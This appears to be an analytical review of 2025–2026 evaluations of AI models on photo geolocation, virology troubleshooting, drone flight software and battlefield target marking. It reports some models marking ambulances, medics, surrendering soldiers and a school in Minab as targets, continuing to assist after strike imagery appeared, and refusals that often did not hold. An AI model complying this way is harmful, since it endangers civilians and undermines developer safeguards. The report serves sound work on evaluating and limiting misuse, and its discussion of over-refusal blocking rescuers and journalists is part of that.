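Some differences between the two tasks favor the players, and others favor the models. GeoGuessr players can turn around and move along the street, while the models received one still picture. This probably helps the players a great deal, since PIGEON's median error more than doubled when it had one picture instead of four. But the game's locations get harder as a match goes on, and a player may have as little as 15 seconds left once the opponent has guessed. PIGEON also did worse in live matches than on the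 researchers' test set. People tend to photograph famous and busy places, whereas a Street View scene is often an empty road.

The players were also competing in a game, without maps or search engines. A professional investigator may use both and spend hours on one photograph. Such an investigator's performance would be the more relevant standard for "superhuman" in intelligence work, and neither Anthropic nor Haas and colleagues measured it.

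### Bellingcat's unpublished photographs

Bellingcat, an organisation that investigates wars and crimes using publicly available material, has tested how well models locate photographs for several years. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, wrote in April 2025 that the models had improved dramatically since 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, OpenAI's o4-mini-high was the clear winner in the 500 tests run in June 2025. Two months later, Google's AI Mode came first.

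In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) ran a third round of tests to check Anthropic's claim. They used 52 photographs that had never appeared on the internet and were harder than those in earlier rounds, and asked each model for a single pair of coordinates. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best. The leading models placed more than half of the photographs within 25 km of where they were taken, and several models placed at least 10 within 1 km.

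Ten out of 52 is 19%, which is close to the shares Anthropic measured. The results of the two tests are therefore fairly consistent, and the main difference is the standard used to judge them. Anthropic compared the models with people guessing quickly and found the models better, while Postma and Ramalho judged them by whether they found the exact spot, as an investigator needs, and found none of them close to perfect. With so few photographs, a difference of three or four between two models could easily be due to chance.

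The Chinese test used only ten photographs, from ten countries, and ran each model once. ChatGPT's median error was 0.39 km, far smaller than any in Anthropic's test, and six of its answers were within 1 km. Web search may explain part of this, but DeepSeek could also search, and its median error was 420 km. Gemini's was 259 km, partly because it mistook a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles for Japan. The fact-checkers had rated that photograph the easiest of the ten, so a person's sense of how hard a photograph is to locate is a poor guide to whether it is safe to post.

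### What the GeoGuessr score hides

Many of these tests report a GeoGuessr score, which runs from 0 to 5,000 points per picture. Haas and colleagues worked out the formula by recording results from the game. For an error of x kilometres it is approximately

score = 5000 × exp(−x / 1492.7)

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 4,998 |
| 5 km | 4,983 |
| 200 km | 4,373 |
| 2,000 km | 1,309 |

An answer that is 5 km off earns only 15 points fewer than one that is 0.5 km off, which is reasonable for a game that covers the whole world. But with the larger error, someone trying to find a person has to search about 79 square kilometres instead of about 0.8. In a city with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, about 393,000 people live in the larger area and about 3,900 in the smaller one.

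The score also penalises rare large errors more than frequent small ones. Suppose one system is 0.3 km off on nine photographs and 10,000 km off on the tenth, while another is 20 km off on all ten. The first scores about 44,997 points and the second about 49,335, although only the first ever finds the right neighbourhood. Something similar happened in the test by 澎湃新闻, where ChatGPT had the smallest median error, but the Chinese chatbot Doubao and a commercial service called GeoSeer scored higher overall because they made fewer large errors.

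Postma and Ramalho therefore added a second measure, the Mean Log Score, which runs from 0 to 100. It uses a logarithmic scale, so cutting the error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. A safety assessment that relied on the GeoGuessr score alone could miss when a model moves from finding the right city to finding the right street, because the score is already close to its maximum by then.

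### Investigators and stalkers

Geolocation is one of the main methods of open-source research, as Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* explains. If a video claims to show an attack on a particular town, an investigator can check whether the buildings and skyline match the town's. Police who have a photograph of a kidnapped person or an abused child could use the same skill to find the room or street where it was taken. Other uses include navigation, cataloguing archives and teaching geography.

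Specialised tools can help with this work without identifying the place themselves. DW's *Geolocation Tool SPOT* describes a free service from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The user describes what a picture shows, such as a church within 100 metres of a ten-storey building, and the service searches OpenStreetMap, a public map database, for places that match. The user still has to recognise the important features and check the candidates.

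Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) examines the risks of using computer vision to locate photographs. The campaign group wrote it with researchers at three universities and funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It accepts that the ability can help journalism and robotics, but warns of covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, and harassers publishing people's private details. It also warns that some threats fall mainly on women, that companies could sell locations inferred from their users' pictures, and that people may stop attending protests or posting about them. According to the paper, most people don't know that widely available tools can work out where their photographs were taken.

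The report deliberately concentrates on risks, and neither a list of possible harms nor the tests show how often those harms occur. The tests start from a photograph that could come from anywhere in the world, but a stalker often knows the target's city already and needs only to find the place within it. Giving the models the city would remove their largest errors but leave the task they do worst, finding the exact spot. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to what a stalker would gain. The tests also score one photograph at a time, although most people who post pictures post many, so the scores probably understate the risk.

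Errors also affect investigators and stalkers differently. Bellingcat's reputation depends on being right, so it checks every location before publishing. A stalker can check a guess by going to the place, and if the guess is wrong, a stranger may suffer. Postma and Ramalho make a similar point about military use, where a wrong location can get people killed.

### When cost was the protection

Anthropic argues that this ability matters because much of what protects people from being found is the cost of searching for them. The photographs, posts and records that would locate someone are often public or cheap to buy, but searching and comparing them used to require trained analysts, whose time was too expensive to spend on most people. If a model can do the analysts' work, people lose that protection even though no new information about them has become public.

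Anthropic's test on text supports the first half of the argument. The company asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts, with names removed. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of them, or 8%, within 1 km. Of these, 95 had named a university hall, a venue, a street or something equally specific, and had been hard to find only because nobody had a reason to read their posts. Another 17 revealed where they lived through clues such as slang, local radio stations and sports teams. Anthropic considers the other 23 mostly lucky guesses.

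The evidence that the cost has fallen is weaker. In another test, models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. However, a language model had written the posts, and Anthropic says they were not fully realistic. The company also says it did not measure uplift directly. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to present them as powerful, but this finding is also unflattering to them.

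The need to check a model's answers limits how much money it saves. Higgins compared the models to an electric whisk, which does the same job faster but leaves the cook to check the result. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst costs $50 an hour and takes two hours to locate a photograph, or $100 each. A model costs five cents per photograph and locates 23.7% of them within 1 km, as Mythos Preview did, and a person paid the same hourly rate takes ten minutes to check each answer. For 10,000 photographs, the model would cost $500 and the checking about $83,000, which is about $35 for each photograph located within 1 km, or roughly a third of the cost of using the analyst alone.

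Without the checking, the cost falls to about 21 cents. Users who can tolerate mistakes therefore save the most, such as a government that wants a rough list of who attended a protest and doesn't mind questioning the wrong people. A newsroom that verifies every location saves much less, though a small newsroom may still be able to take on cases it could not afford before.

The argument fits mass tracking better than stalking. A state with millions of photographs was limited by the number of its analysts, and a model removes that limit. A stalker with a single target and plenty of time was limited by lack of skill instead. A model supplies some of that skill, but only a direct measurement of uplift could show how much.

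Refusals are of limited help to developers trying to prevent these uses. GeoSeer refused to locate four of Bellingcat's 52 photographs, labelling them unsuitable for geolocation without giving a reason. A model that refused all requests to locate photographs would block journalists as well as stalkers, because both would send the same kind of picture and ask the same question.

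## Troubleshooting virology experiments from pictures

Scientists often use pictures, such as microscope images of cells, to work out why an experiment failed. General-purpose models can answer questions about these pictures, though their developers did not build them for this. They outscore specialists on one test of practical virology. But in a laboratory trial, beginners with access to models of the same generation completed the main tasks no more often than beginners without access.

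### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people know from practice and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced researcher can see that a cell culture looks unhealthy before any measurement confirms it. Tacit knowledge includes advice that nobody has written down in one place, such as which of several likely mistakes to suspect first, and physical skills, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately.

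Assessments of biological weapons have often treated tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Anyone can read a published method, but someone who can't get it to work needs help from an expert, and most experts work in universities, companies or government laboratories. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes the usual path to this expertise, which involves several degrees, a literature full of jargon, and a series of approvals before a researcher may handle dangerous pathogens and begin to learn the practical skills.

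### How specialists built the test

Jasper Götting and colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, published the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. They wanted to measure how well AI could help with troubleshooting, because many existing tests asked only for facts. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, they recruited virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience, and 68 of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

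That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The team excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that they judged too hazardous. The test covers only standard techniques that researchers use every day for beneficial work, so a high score is not direct evidence that a model can help with the most dangerous work.

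For comparison, virologists with internet access answered questions chosen to match the areas they considered their own. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. SecureBio has since tested newer models:

| Model | Score | Share of experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
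| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (before release, April 2026) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (before release, mid-2026) | about 54% | 100% |

The last result comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI turned off its filters for biological content during both 2026 assessments, so the scores reflect the models' knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from them.

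Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median expert, came out in February 2024, more than a year before the test that revealed its ability. SecureBio attributes this unplanned ability to the breadth of the training data, which contains advice scattered across papers, patents and online forums. Most specialists know only a small part of that material.

### What a score of 22% means

The average score of 22.1% understates the virologists' competence. According to SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, a correct response in the multiple-choice version has to include all the right answers. Suppose a question lists five statements and counts as correct only if the person judges all five correctly. If errors are independent, someone who is right about each statement 74% of the time would score 22%, while someone who is right 85% of the time would score 44%. A difference of 11 points per statement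 would therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the experts and o3.

The correct answers are also just those that a few specialists agreed on. SecureBio interprets the results as evidence that models are good at identifying the expert consensus, while individual experts are worse at it than the team expected. In practice, researchers ask several colleagues about a problem, and a group of virologists would probably have scored higher than one working alone. The team also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the official answers to a few questions, and some of those answers may be wrong.

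The choice of questions may have widened the gap further. Götting and colleagues discarded questions that a person could answer by searching, but they did not discard questions that were easy for models. The remaining questions are therefore ones on which searching helps people least. The 2026 models outscored every expert, so these problems don't reverse the result, but the test is a poor measure of how far the models are ahead of a working laboratory.

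### How much depends on the pictures

About two-thirds of the questions contain an image, but looking at images may account for less than two-thirds of a model's score. If o3 had answered all 101 text-only questions correctly, it would have needed only 40 of the 221 image questions to reach 43.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54%, so it must have answered at least 73 of the image questions correctly, or a third. Models may also be able to answer some of these questions from the accompanying text alone. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept most of their accuracy on other visual tests when the images were missing.

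Other evidence also suggests that written knowledge matters a great deal. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), an evaluation of 27 language models on eight biology tests found that text-only questions were enough to show the main trends. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the experts' average on the text-only questions as 21.1%, almost the same as on the whole test, so the images don't seem to have made the questions much easier or harder for people. The comparison is approximate because the report's counts, 279 questions in total and 172 with images, differ from the original numbers.

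A smaller exercise provides better evidence of visual ability. When SecureBio's biologists questioned GPT-5.5 before its release, one of them showed it two figures from an unpublished study, so the model could not have memorised them from a published paper. SecureBio reports that it interpreted both correctly and understood why they mattered. But this was one conversation, and the person who judged the answer knew which model had given it.

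### A trial with 153 beginners

The test measures how well models answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether people do better laboratory work with models than without. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models included o3 and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all without safety classifiers.

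The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that represented stages of work with viruses. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers used harmless materials and designed the tasks so that the products could not be combined into anything dangerous. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

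The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

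They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have had no effect or even made success less likely, but an average improvement of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. Participants with models tended to get further even when they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among participants with models than among those without.

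The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), but participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Saving six days in eight weeks would be worthwhile for a student learning the technique.

The trial's funders, who had no authority over its design, included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Götting, who helped make the virology test, sat on the independent committee that decided which participants had followed the protocol.

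### Why both results can hold

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test come from specialists who have already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, which a beginner would have to do alone. Suppose a beginner notices a problem 60% of the time, describes it well enough half the time, gets the right answer from the model half the time, and carries out the advice correctly 60% of the time. The model would then help the beginner solve 9% of problems. If the model were always right and the other rates stayed the same, this would rise to 18%. A better model might also help with noticing and describing problems, but the user would still have to act on the advice.

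The participants' behaviour fits this explanation. Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but requested the correct ones no more often. Those who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the models' users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the other group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

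Pictures made less difference than the virology test might suggest. Among participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image, and the number of images uploaded did not predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos show how to do the work by hand, which a model's comments on a photograph of a culture do not.

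The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of general training in using them, and more skilled users might have got better results. Hong and colleagues accept that the benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to beginners while their own trial understates what proficient users could do.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which beginners did eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The estimated effect in the laboratory is much smaller, which again suggests a gap between answering questions and doing laboratory work, although the tasks and models also differed.

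### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge offers little protection and that safety assessments that rely on it create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and to past efforts to document laboratory work with viruses. From these cases they identify the elements that make a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can describe these elements in words. They also held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate enough to help a motivated person develop a biological weapon.

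SecureBio also answers the objection that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask. It argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can take a beginner to the point where they need expert help. The test's questions cover just those points, because virologists chose problems on which people are likely to fail without experienced guidance.

An AI Frontiers article by people involved in the test counts a few hundred virologists from top programmes, almost none of whom want to cause a pandemic. It argues that if hundreds of millions of people can obtain the same skills from a model, the probability that someone will deliberately release a pathogen rises by orders of magnitude. This calculation assumes that people who can get the advice also have the skill, but in the trial, people with access to the advice completed the central tasks about as rarely as people without it.

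The trial is the best evidence on the other side, partly because its conditions favoured the participants. They had a working laboratory, a list of materials that included the right ones, weeks of paid time and models without safety classifiers, yet about 94% did not complete the central tasks. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment, avoid attention, and join the separate steps into one process, none of which the trial required. Chan and colleagues conclude that physical execution and tacit knowledge remain substantial barriers. They cite two earlier experiments on planning attacks, one by OpenAI with 100 participants and one by RAND, that found no statistically significant benefit from language models.

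This side can also object that Brent and McKelvey judged written guidance without testing whether anyone could follow it. Chan and colleagues present the RAND paper as a later reply to studies like the trial, but RAND published it on 31 December 2025, seven weeks before the trial's results, so it does not address them.

The two sides disagree most about what stopped the beginners, and on this question the trial supports the sceptics less than its main result suggests. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, which are the classic examples of tacit knowledge. Yet 55.3% of the beginners who had only the internet managed it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say that this was much better than expected and challenges the usual assumption about tacit knowledge, though they had assumed 53% for that group when planning the trial.

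Some of the worst difficulties came from written knowledge instead. One task required participants to analyse genetic sequences and choose matching materials, and the models often got both wrong. Newer models and specialised biology tools may make fewer of these mistakes, and laboratory robots could take over some of the manual work, but people will still need to obtain materials and equipment.

The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not give beginners a large average advantage in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence about unusually capable people. Nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks, and a misuse assessment has to consider the most capable people as well as the average. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The virology test is a reason to take that warning seriously, but it can't show how many more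 people would succeed.

People with some training may gain more from models than beginners do. Chan and colleagues suggest that a person with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers, and that an expert in a neighbouring field can use a model to fill gaps. SecureBio's biologists judged, without a comparison group, that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human judgement.

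SecureBio, one of the test's makers, proposes that publicly available models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while vetted scientists and institutions keep access to it. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that the model and its filters together refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of harmless ones. The best systems it has tested refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

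If the sceptics are right, such limits prevent little misuse by beginners, but they are only a small burden on legitimate researchers as long as vetting is quick. The burden would grow if ordinary laboratories came to depend on the models. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part in the test, almost all expected a model this good to make them much more productive, but none was using one in their work.

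## Flying drones and marking military targets

In the virology trial, beginners had to carry out a model's advice by hand. Drones require less manual work because software can fly them. A general-purpose model can write that software or report what the drone's pictures show. Tests published in 2026 covered both uses. The models' programming was uneven, but most of them readily marked targets in pictures of a battlefield.

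Most of the skills involved have civilian uses. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), who built tests for drones that use vision-language models, list disaster relief, farm monitoring and inspection. With such drones, a rescue team can search a hillside for a missing walker, a farmer can find the dry part of a field, and an engineer can examine the underside of a bridge, where satellite navigation often fails. Military drones also have to find things in images and reach places without a pilot's help.

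### Following a person through an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical tasks, worked with Anthropic on a demonstration called Project Pilot and built a benchmark called Drone-Bench from it. The goal is to use a small drone to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Anthropic considers this more useful and more worrying than Project Fetch, in which a robot dog had to fetch a beach ball. Rescuers could use such a system to find survivors, but a stalker or an overreaching police force could use it to track someone.

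The model writes programs and does not steer the drone itself. Andon Labs split the job into five sub-tasks. In Reconstruct, the program turns videos of the office into a map of obstacles. In Localize, it works out the drone's position on the map from the camera's view. In Navigate, it plans a route between rooms and flies it. In Detect, it finds a person from a reference photograph, and in Follow, it keeps that person in view as they move. Andon Labs recreated every sub-task in simulation to test each model many times.

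The company's staff solved the same sub-tasks with the help of coding agents, which are models that write and run programs. A model passes a sub-task if it does at least as well as the staff did. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, so specialists could probably do better.

Andon Labs tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from GPT-4o, the oldest, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task, and Anthropic's Fable 5 did best. It reached the baseline on four sub-tasks in the best of ten runs, and on three on average over the runs. The best score on Reconstruct was about 47% of the baseline.

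The best runs were about six months ahead of the averages, so Fable 5's average performance roughly matched earlier models' best runs from the start of 2026. A rescue team that needs new software in an emergency depends on average performance. Someone with more time can test ten programs, keep the one that works and copy it, so the best run is the better guide to planned misuse.

The researchers then let Fable 5 attempt the whole job on a real drone. It detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline programs, but it could not get from one room to another. Errors in its map carried over into the next two steps, and it flew the drone at a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

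Anthropic had no access to the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have trained its models on the test. However, Andon Labs tested only slow flight in a single office with few people, and it included no open-weight models.

### Why five scores warn earlier than one

A test of the whole job would simply have recorded that Fable 5 failed. The five scores reveal how close it came.

Suppose a job succeeds only if all five of its steps do, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the job 3.1% of the time. A model that gets four of the steps right 95% of the time each, and the fifth only 4% of the time, completes it 3.3% of the time, so the two score almost the same on a test of the whole job. But if the next version of each model raises one weak step to 95%, the first model's success rate rises to 5.9% and the second's to 77%, an increase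 that only someone who had measured the individual steps would have expected.

Anthropic makes the same argument about Drone-Bench. It regards Reconstruct as the only part models cannot yet do, and expects success on the whole job to come suddenly once a model can do that part.

This kind of warning depends on choosing the right sub-tasks. The five that Andon Labs treats as necessary are necessary only for one way of doing the job. A person looking for a colleague in an unfamiliar office doesn't map the building first. A drone that could search the same way would not need Reconstruct, so the low score on that sub-task would be falsely reassuring.

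Alternatively, the model can look at each picture and choose each movement. Andon Labs found that models did this badly and too slowly to follow anyone. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, published in September 2026, tested this direct control method. Small open models navigated well, but they often broke the rules for giving commands or failed to end the task properly. These faults seem easier to fix than poor visual perception, so it may be worth scoring direct control separately.

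The real flight showed that the steps also affect one another. A program can pass Localize in simulation and still fail when it has to use a bad map, so passing four of the five steps does not mean it can do four-fifths of the job.

*DroneBench*, which is separate from Andon Labs' Drone-Bench, divides drone engineering into four different tasks, and recent models succeed at more than half of them. Models also improved steadily on it from one generation to the next, so the trend in Drone-Bench is less likely to come from Andon Labs' choice of steps.

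### Flight software for simulated weapons

The September 2026 report in which Anthropic tested photo geolocation also contains three tests of flight software for weapons. The models wrote programs for a simulated quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors. The drone had to hit a vehicle in the first test, drop a weight on a target in the second, and reach a destination despite unreliable satellite navigation in the third. During each flight, the program processed the camera images. Afterwards, the model received the results, including camera images, and could revise its program before the next launch.

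The first test had nine settings, which ranged from a brightly coloured parked car to vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. Each model had five trials of twelve launches in every setting, or 540 launches in total. The table shows how often the drone hit the vehicle:

| Model | Parked and easy to see | Moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
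| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Kimi K3's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its rates in the first two columns imply ten hits, which would already be 1.9% of 540 launches. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

Only Opus 5 hit the vehicle when it was a drab colour, and it did so on 8% of launches. No model succeeded consistently against camouflage, evasion or decoys. The overall figure of 20% therefore depends heavily on how many difficult settings Anthropic included. Civilians, unlike armies, generally do not camouflage their vehicles, so the average understates the risk to an ordinary parked car.

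Camouflage gave less protection in the second test. Mythos Preview's program dropped the weight within five metres of a camouflaged, zigzagging car on 53% of flights, and Opus 5's on 44%. The programs did worse in gusting wind. In the windiest setting, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, and no other model did better than 7%.

How far open-weight models lag behind depends on the difficulty of the task. In the first test, Opus 5's overall hit rate was about twelve times that of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. In the second test, when the target was stationary and clearly marked, Opus 5 succeeded on almost every flight and Kimi K3 on 83%, so the gap is small on easy tasks.

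In the third test, every model except Sonnet 5 could reach the destination when satellite navigation worked normally. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres from the destination and Kimi K3 more than 100 metres. All the models did poorly when the signal was subtly false, and none succeeded in the hardest setting. Better navigation in these conditions would also help bridge inspectors, whose drones can lose the signal too.

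### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic describes its results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, without internet access, ready-made solutions or an engineer to study the flight data. Real drones can also carry better cameras, or a separate device that tracks the target. Anthropic thinks a human partner could correct many of the weaker models' mistakes.

This argument is good for the simulator, where extra help would almost certainly raise the scores, but weaker for real drones. The simulated pictures were much simpler than real ones, so a program could recognise a vehicle more easily. A crash did no damage, and the next launch could follow at once. A program that hits a simulated car on 80% of launches could do much worse outdoors. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces tests on hardware.

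Drone-Bench includes a small check of how well simulated results carry over to a real drone. Fable 5 was good at detecting and following but poor at mapping, both in simulation and on the real drone. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) also describes a real flight, with control software written entirely by a model. That software handled mapping, mission planning and safety rules, which is much easier than catching a vehicle that tries to escape. Software from AI models can therefore work on real drones in calm conditions, but these two cases are little evidence of how it would perform on a battlefield.

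Anthropic reports that its investigators have found people already using models for work on attack drones. This is evidence of demand, but Anthropic did not measure how much the models helped. Some Ukrainian drones already have software that takes over for the last few hundred metres of flight. A government that can get such drones would gain less from a model than a small group without engineers would, though the group would still need aircraft and explosives.

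### Asking models to mark targets

In November 2026, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, an independent evaluation company, tested whether models would look for targets themselves. Their *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They saved almost 200 camera views of the scene and asked models to mark the military targets. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), the whole study covered 14 models from eight developers.

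The main measure was how often a model marked at least one target. NDTV and Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, give these rates for plain requests:

| Model | Responses with at least one target |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 78% |
| Fable 5.2 | 73% |
| Opus 5.5 | 71% |
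| Sonnet 5.5 | 36% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% |

Refusals were uncommon overall, and they often did not hold. No safety classifier ever blocked a request.

These rates measure how often a model complies with requests to mark targets, not how accurately it marks them. Suppose two models each mark something in 70 of 100 pictures, but one marks only tanks and the other marks everyone in sight. Both score 70%, although the second would be far more dangerous to bystanders. A model that refuses every request scores zero whether or not it can distinguish a tank from an ambulance.

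Vals AI found serious mistakes. Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians as targets. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering. But the researchers did not set out to evaluate accuracy, and to calculate an error rate they would also have needed to count correct marks and missed targets. The headline of NDTV's syndicated news report, *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, is fair if "regularly" means repeatedly, but it does not reflect a measured rate.

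In another experiment, the models only had to identify whether a drone's picture showed any people. After each positive answer, the next picture showed the same place after a strike, with people lying on the ground. GPT-6 Astra stopped cooperating in the seventh round, GPT-6.1 Sol in the ninth and Opus 5.5 in the eighteenth. Five other models continued through all of the roughly 30 rounds. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could also choose where the drone went, it began sending the drone only to places without people.

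A rescue team would ask the same question about its own pictures, so a model that refused to answer it at the start would also have to refuse rescuers. The first answer is therefore poor evidence of bad judgement. The answers after the first strike are better evidence of the model's judgement, because by then the pictures showed that the reports were being used for strikes.

### The school in Minab

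Vals AI used real satellite pictures of Minab, in southern Iran, for its third set of tests. A primary school there stands beside a military compound. Vals AI says the United States bombed the school on 28 February 2026. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

The pictures dated from 2024 and 2025. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that they showed a wall that had separated the school from the compound for years. Vals AI asked each model 32 times to identify military targets. It counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline, so a single large box around the whole area might also have counted.

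Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 41%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 34% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 31%. OpenAI's three models never marked it when given plain requests.

Each of these rates combines willingness with accuracy:

P(marks the school) = P(marks anything) × P(marks the school, given that it marks anything)

Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92% of its responses to satellite pictures. If that rate applies to these 32 trials, about 75% of the responses that marked anything marked the school. The older Opus 4.5 marked something in only 6% of its satellite responses, so at that rate it could have marked the school in at most 6% of its responses to the same pictures, however badly it interpreted them.

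OpenAI's zero is ambiguous for the same reason. The models may have recognised the school or declined to mark anything. In a second version of the test, the three models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times out of 32, so they were capable of the mistake. Reluctance probably explains at least part of their better result on plain requests.

Thirty-two trials are also too few for a precise estimate. If the trials were independent, Opus 5.5's true rate for this request could plausibly be from 51% to 82%, and a model with a 9% chance of marking the school would have about a 5% chance of never marking it in 32 trials. Because all the trials concerned one school, they can't show how often a model would make the same mistake elsewhere.

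The tests do not show that any of these models contributed to the real strike, and accounts of its cause differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame human error and outdated information. IBTimes UK cites a Bloomberg report that also blames too much reliance on AI, particularly a targeting system called Maven. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

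If the reviewers did rely on old information, they made a different mistake from the models. Semafor reports that newer satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. The models in the test had recent pictures and several still marked the school, so up-to-date images were not enough to prevent the error.

### What the developers replied

Anthropic told reporters that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do such things. Its rules of 8 October forbid using Claude to build targeting software or weaponise drones. A spokesperson for the company said the test assessed image recognition, not competence in real military operations, and that today's best systems are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also called the results unacceptable and said it had begun work on further safeguards before the report appeared.

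OpenAI also prohibits the uses that Vals AI simulated, and said it is preparing safeguards that cover drones and drone software. Google said it did not design or intend its models for these purposes. The company forbids their use in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. xAI and DeepSeek did not reply to requests for comment, according to the syndicated report NDTV carried.

Google's reply amounts to saying that this use is unplanned, which doesn't make a model any less likely to do it. Bans on users work only after a company notices the misuse, and they don't stop people who run an open-weight model on their own computers, since they don't need an account.

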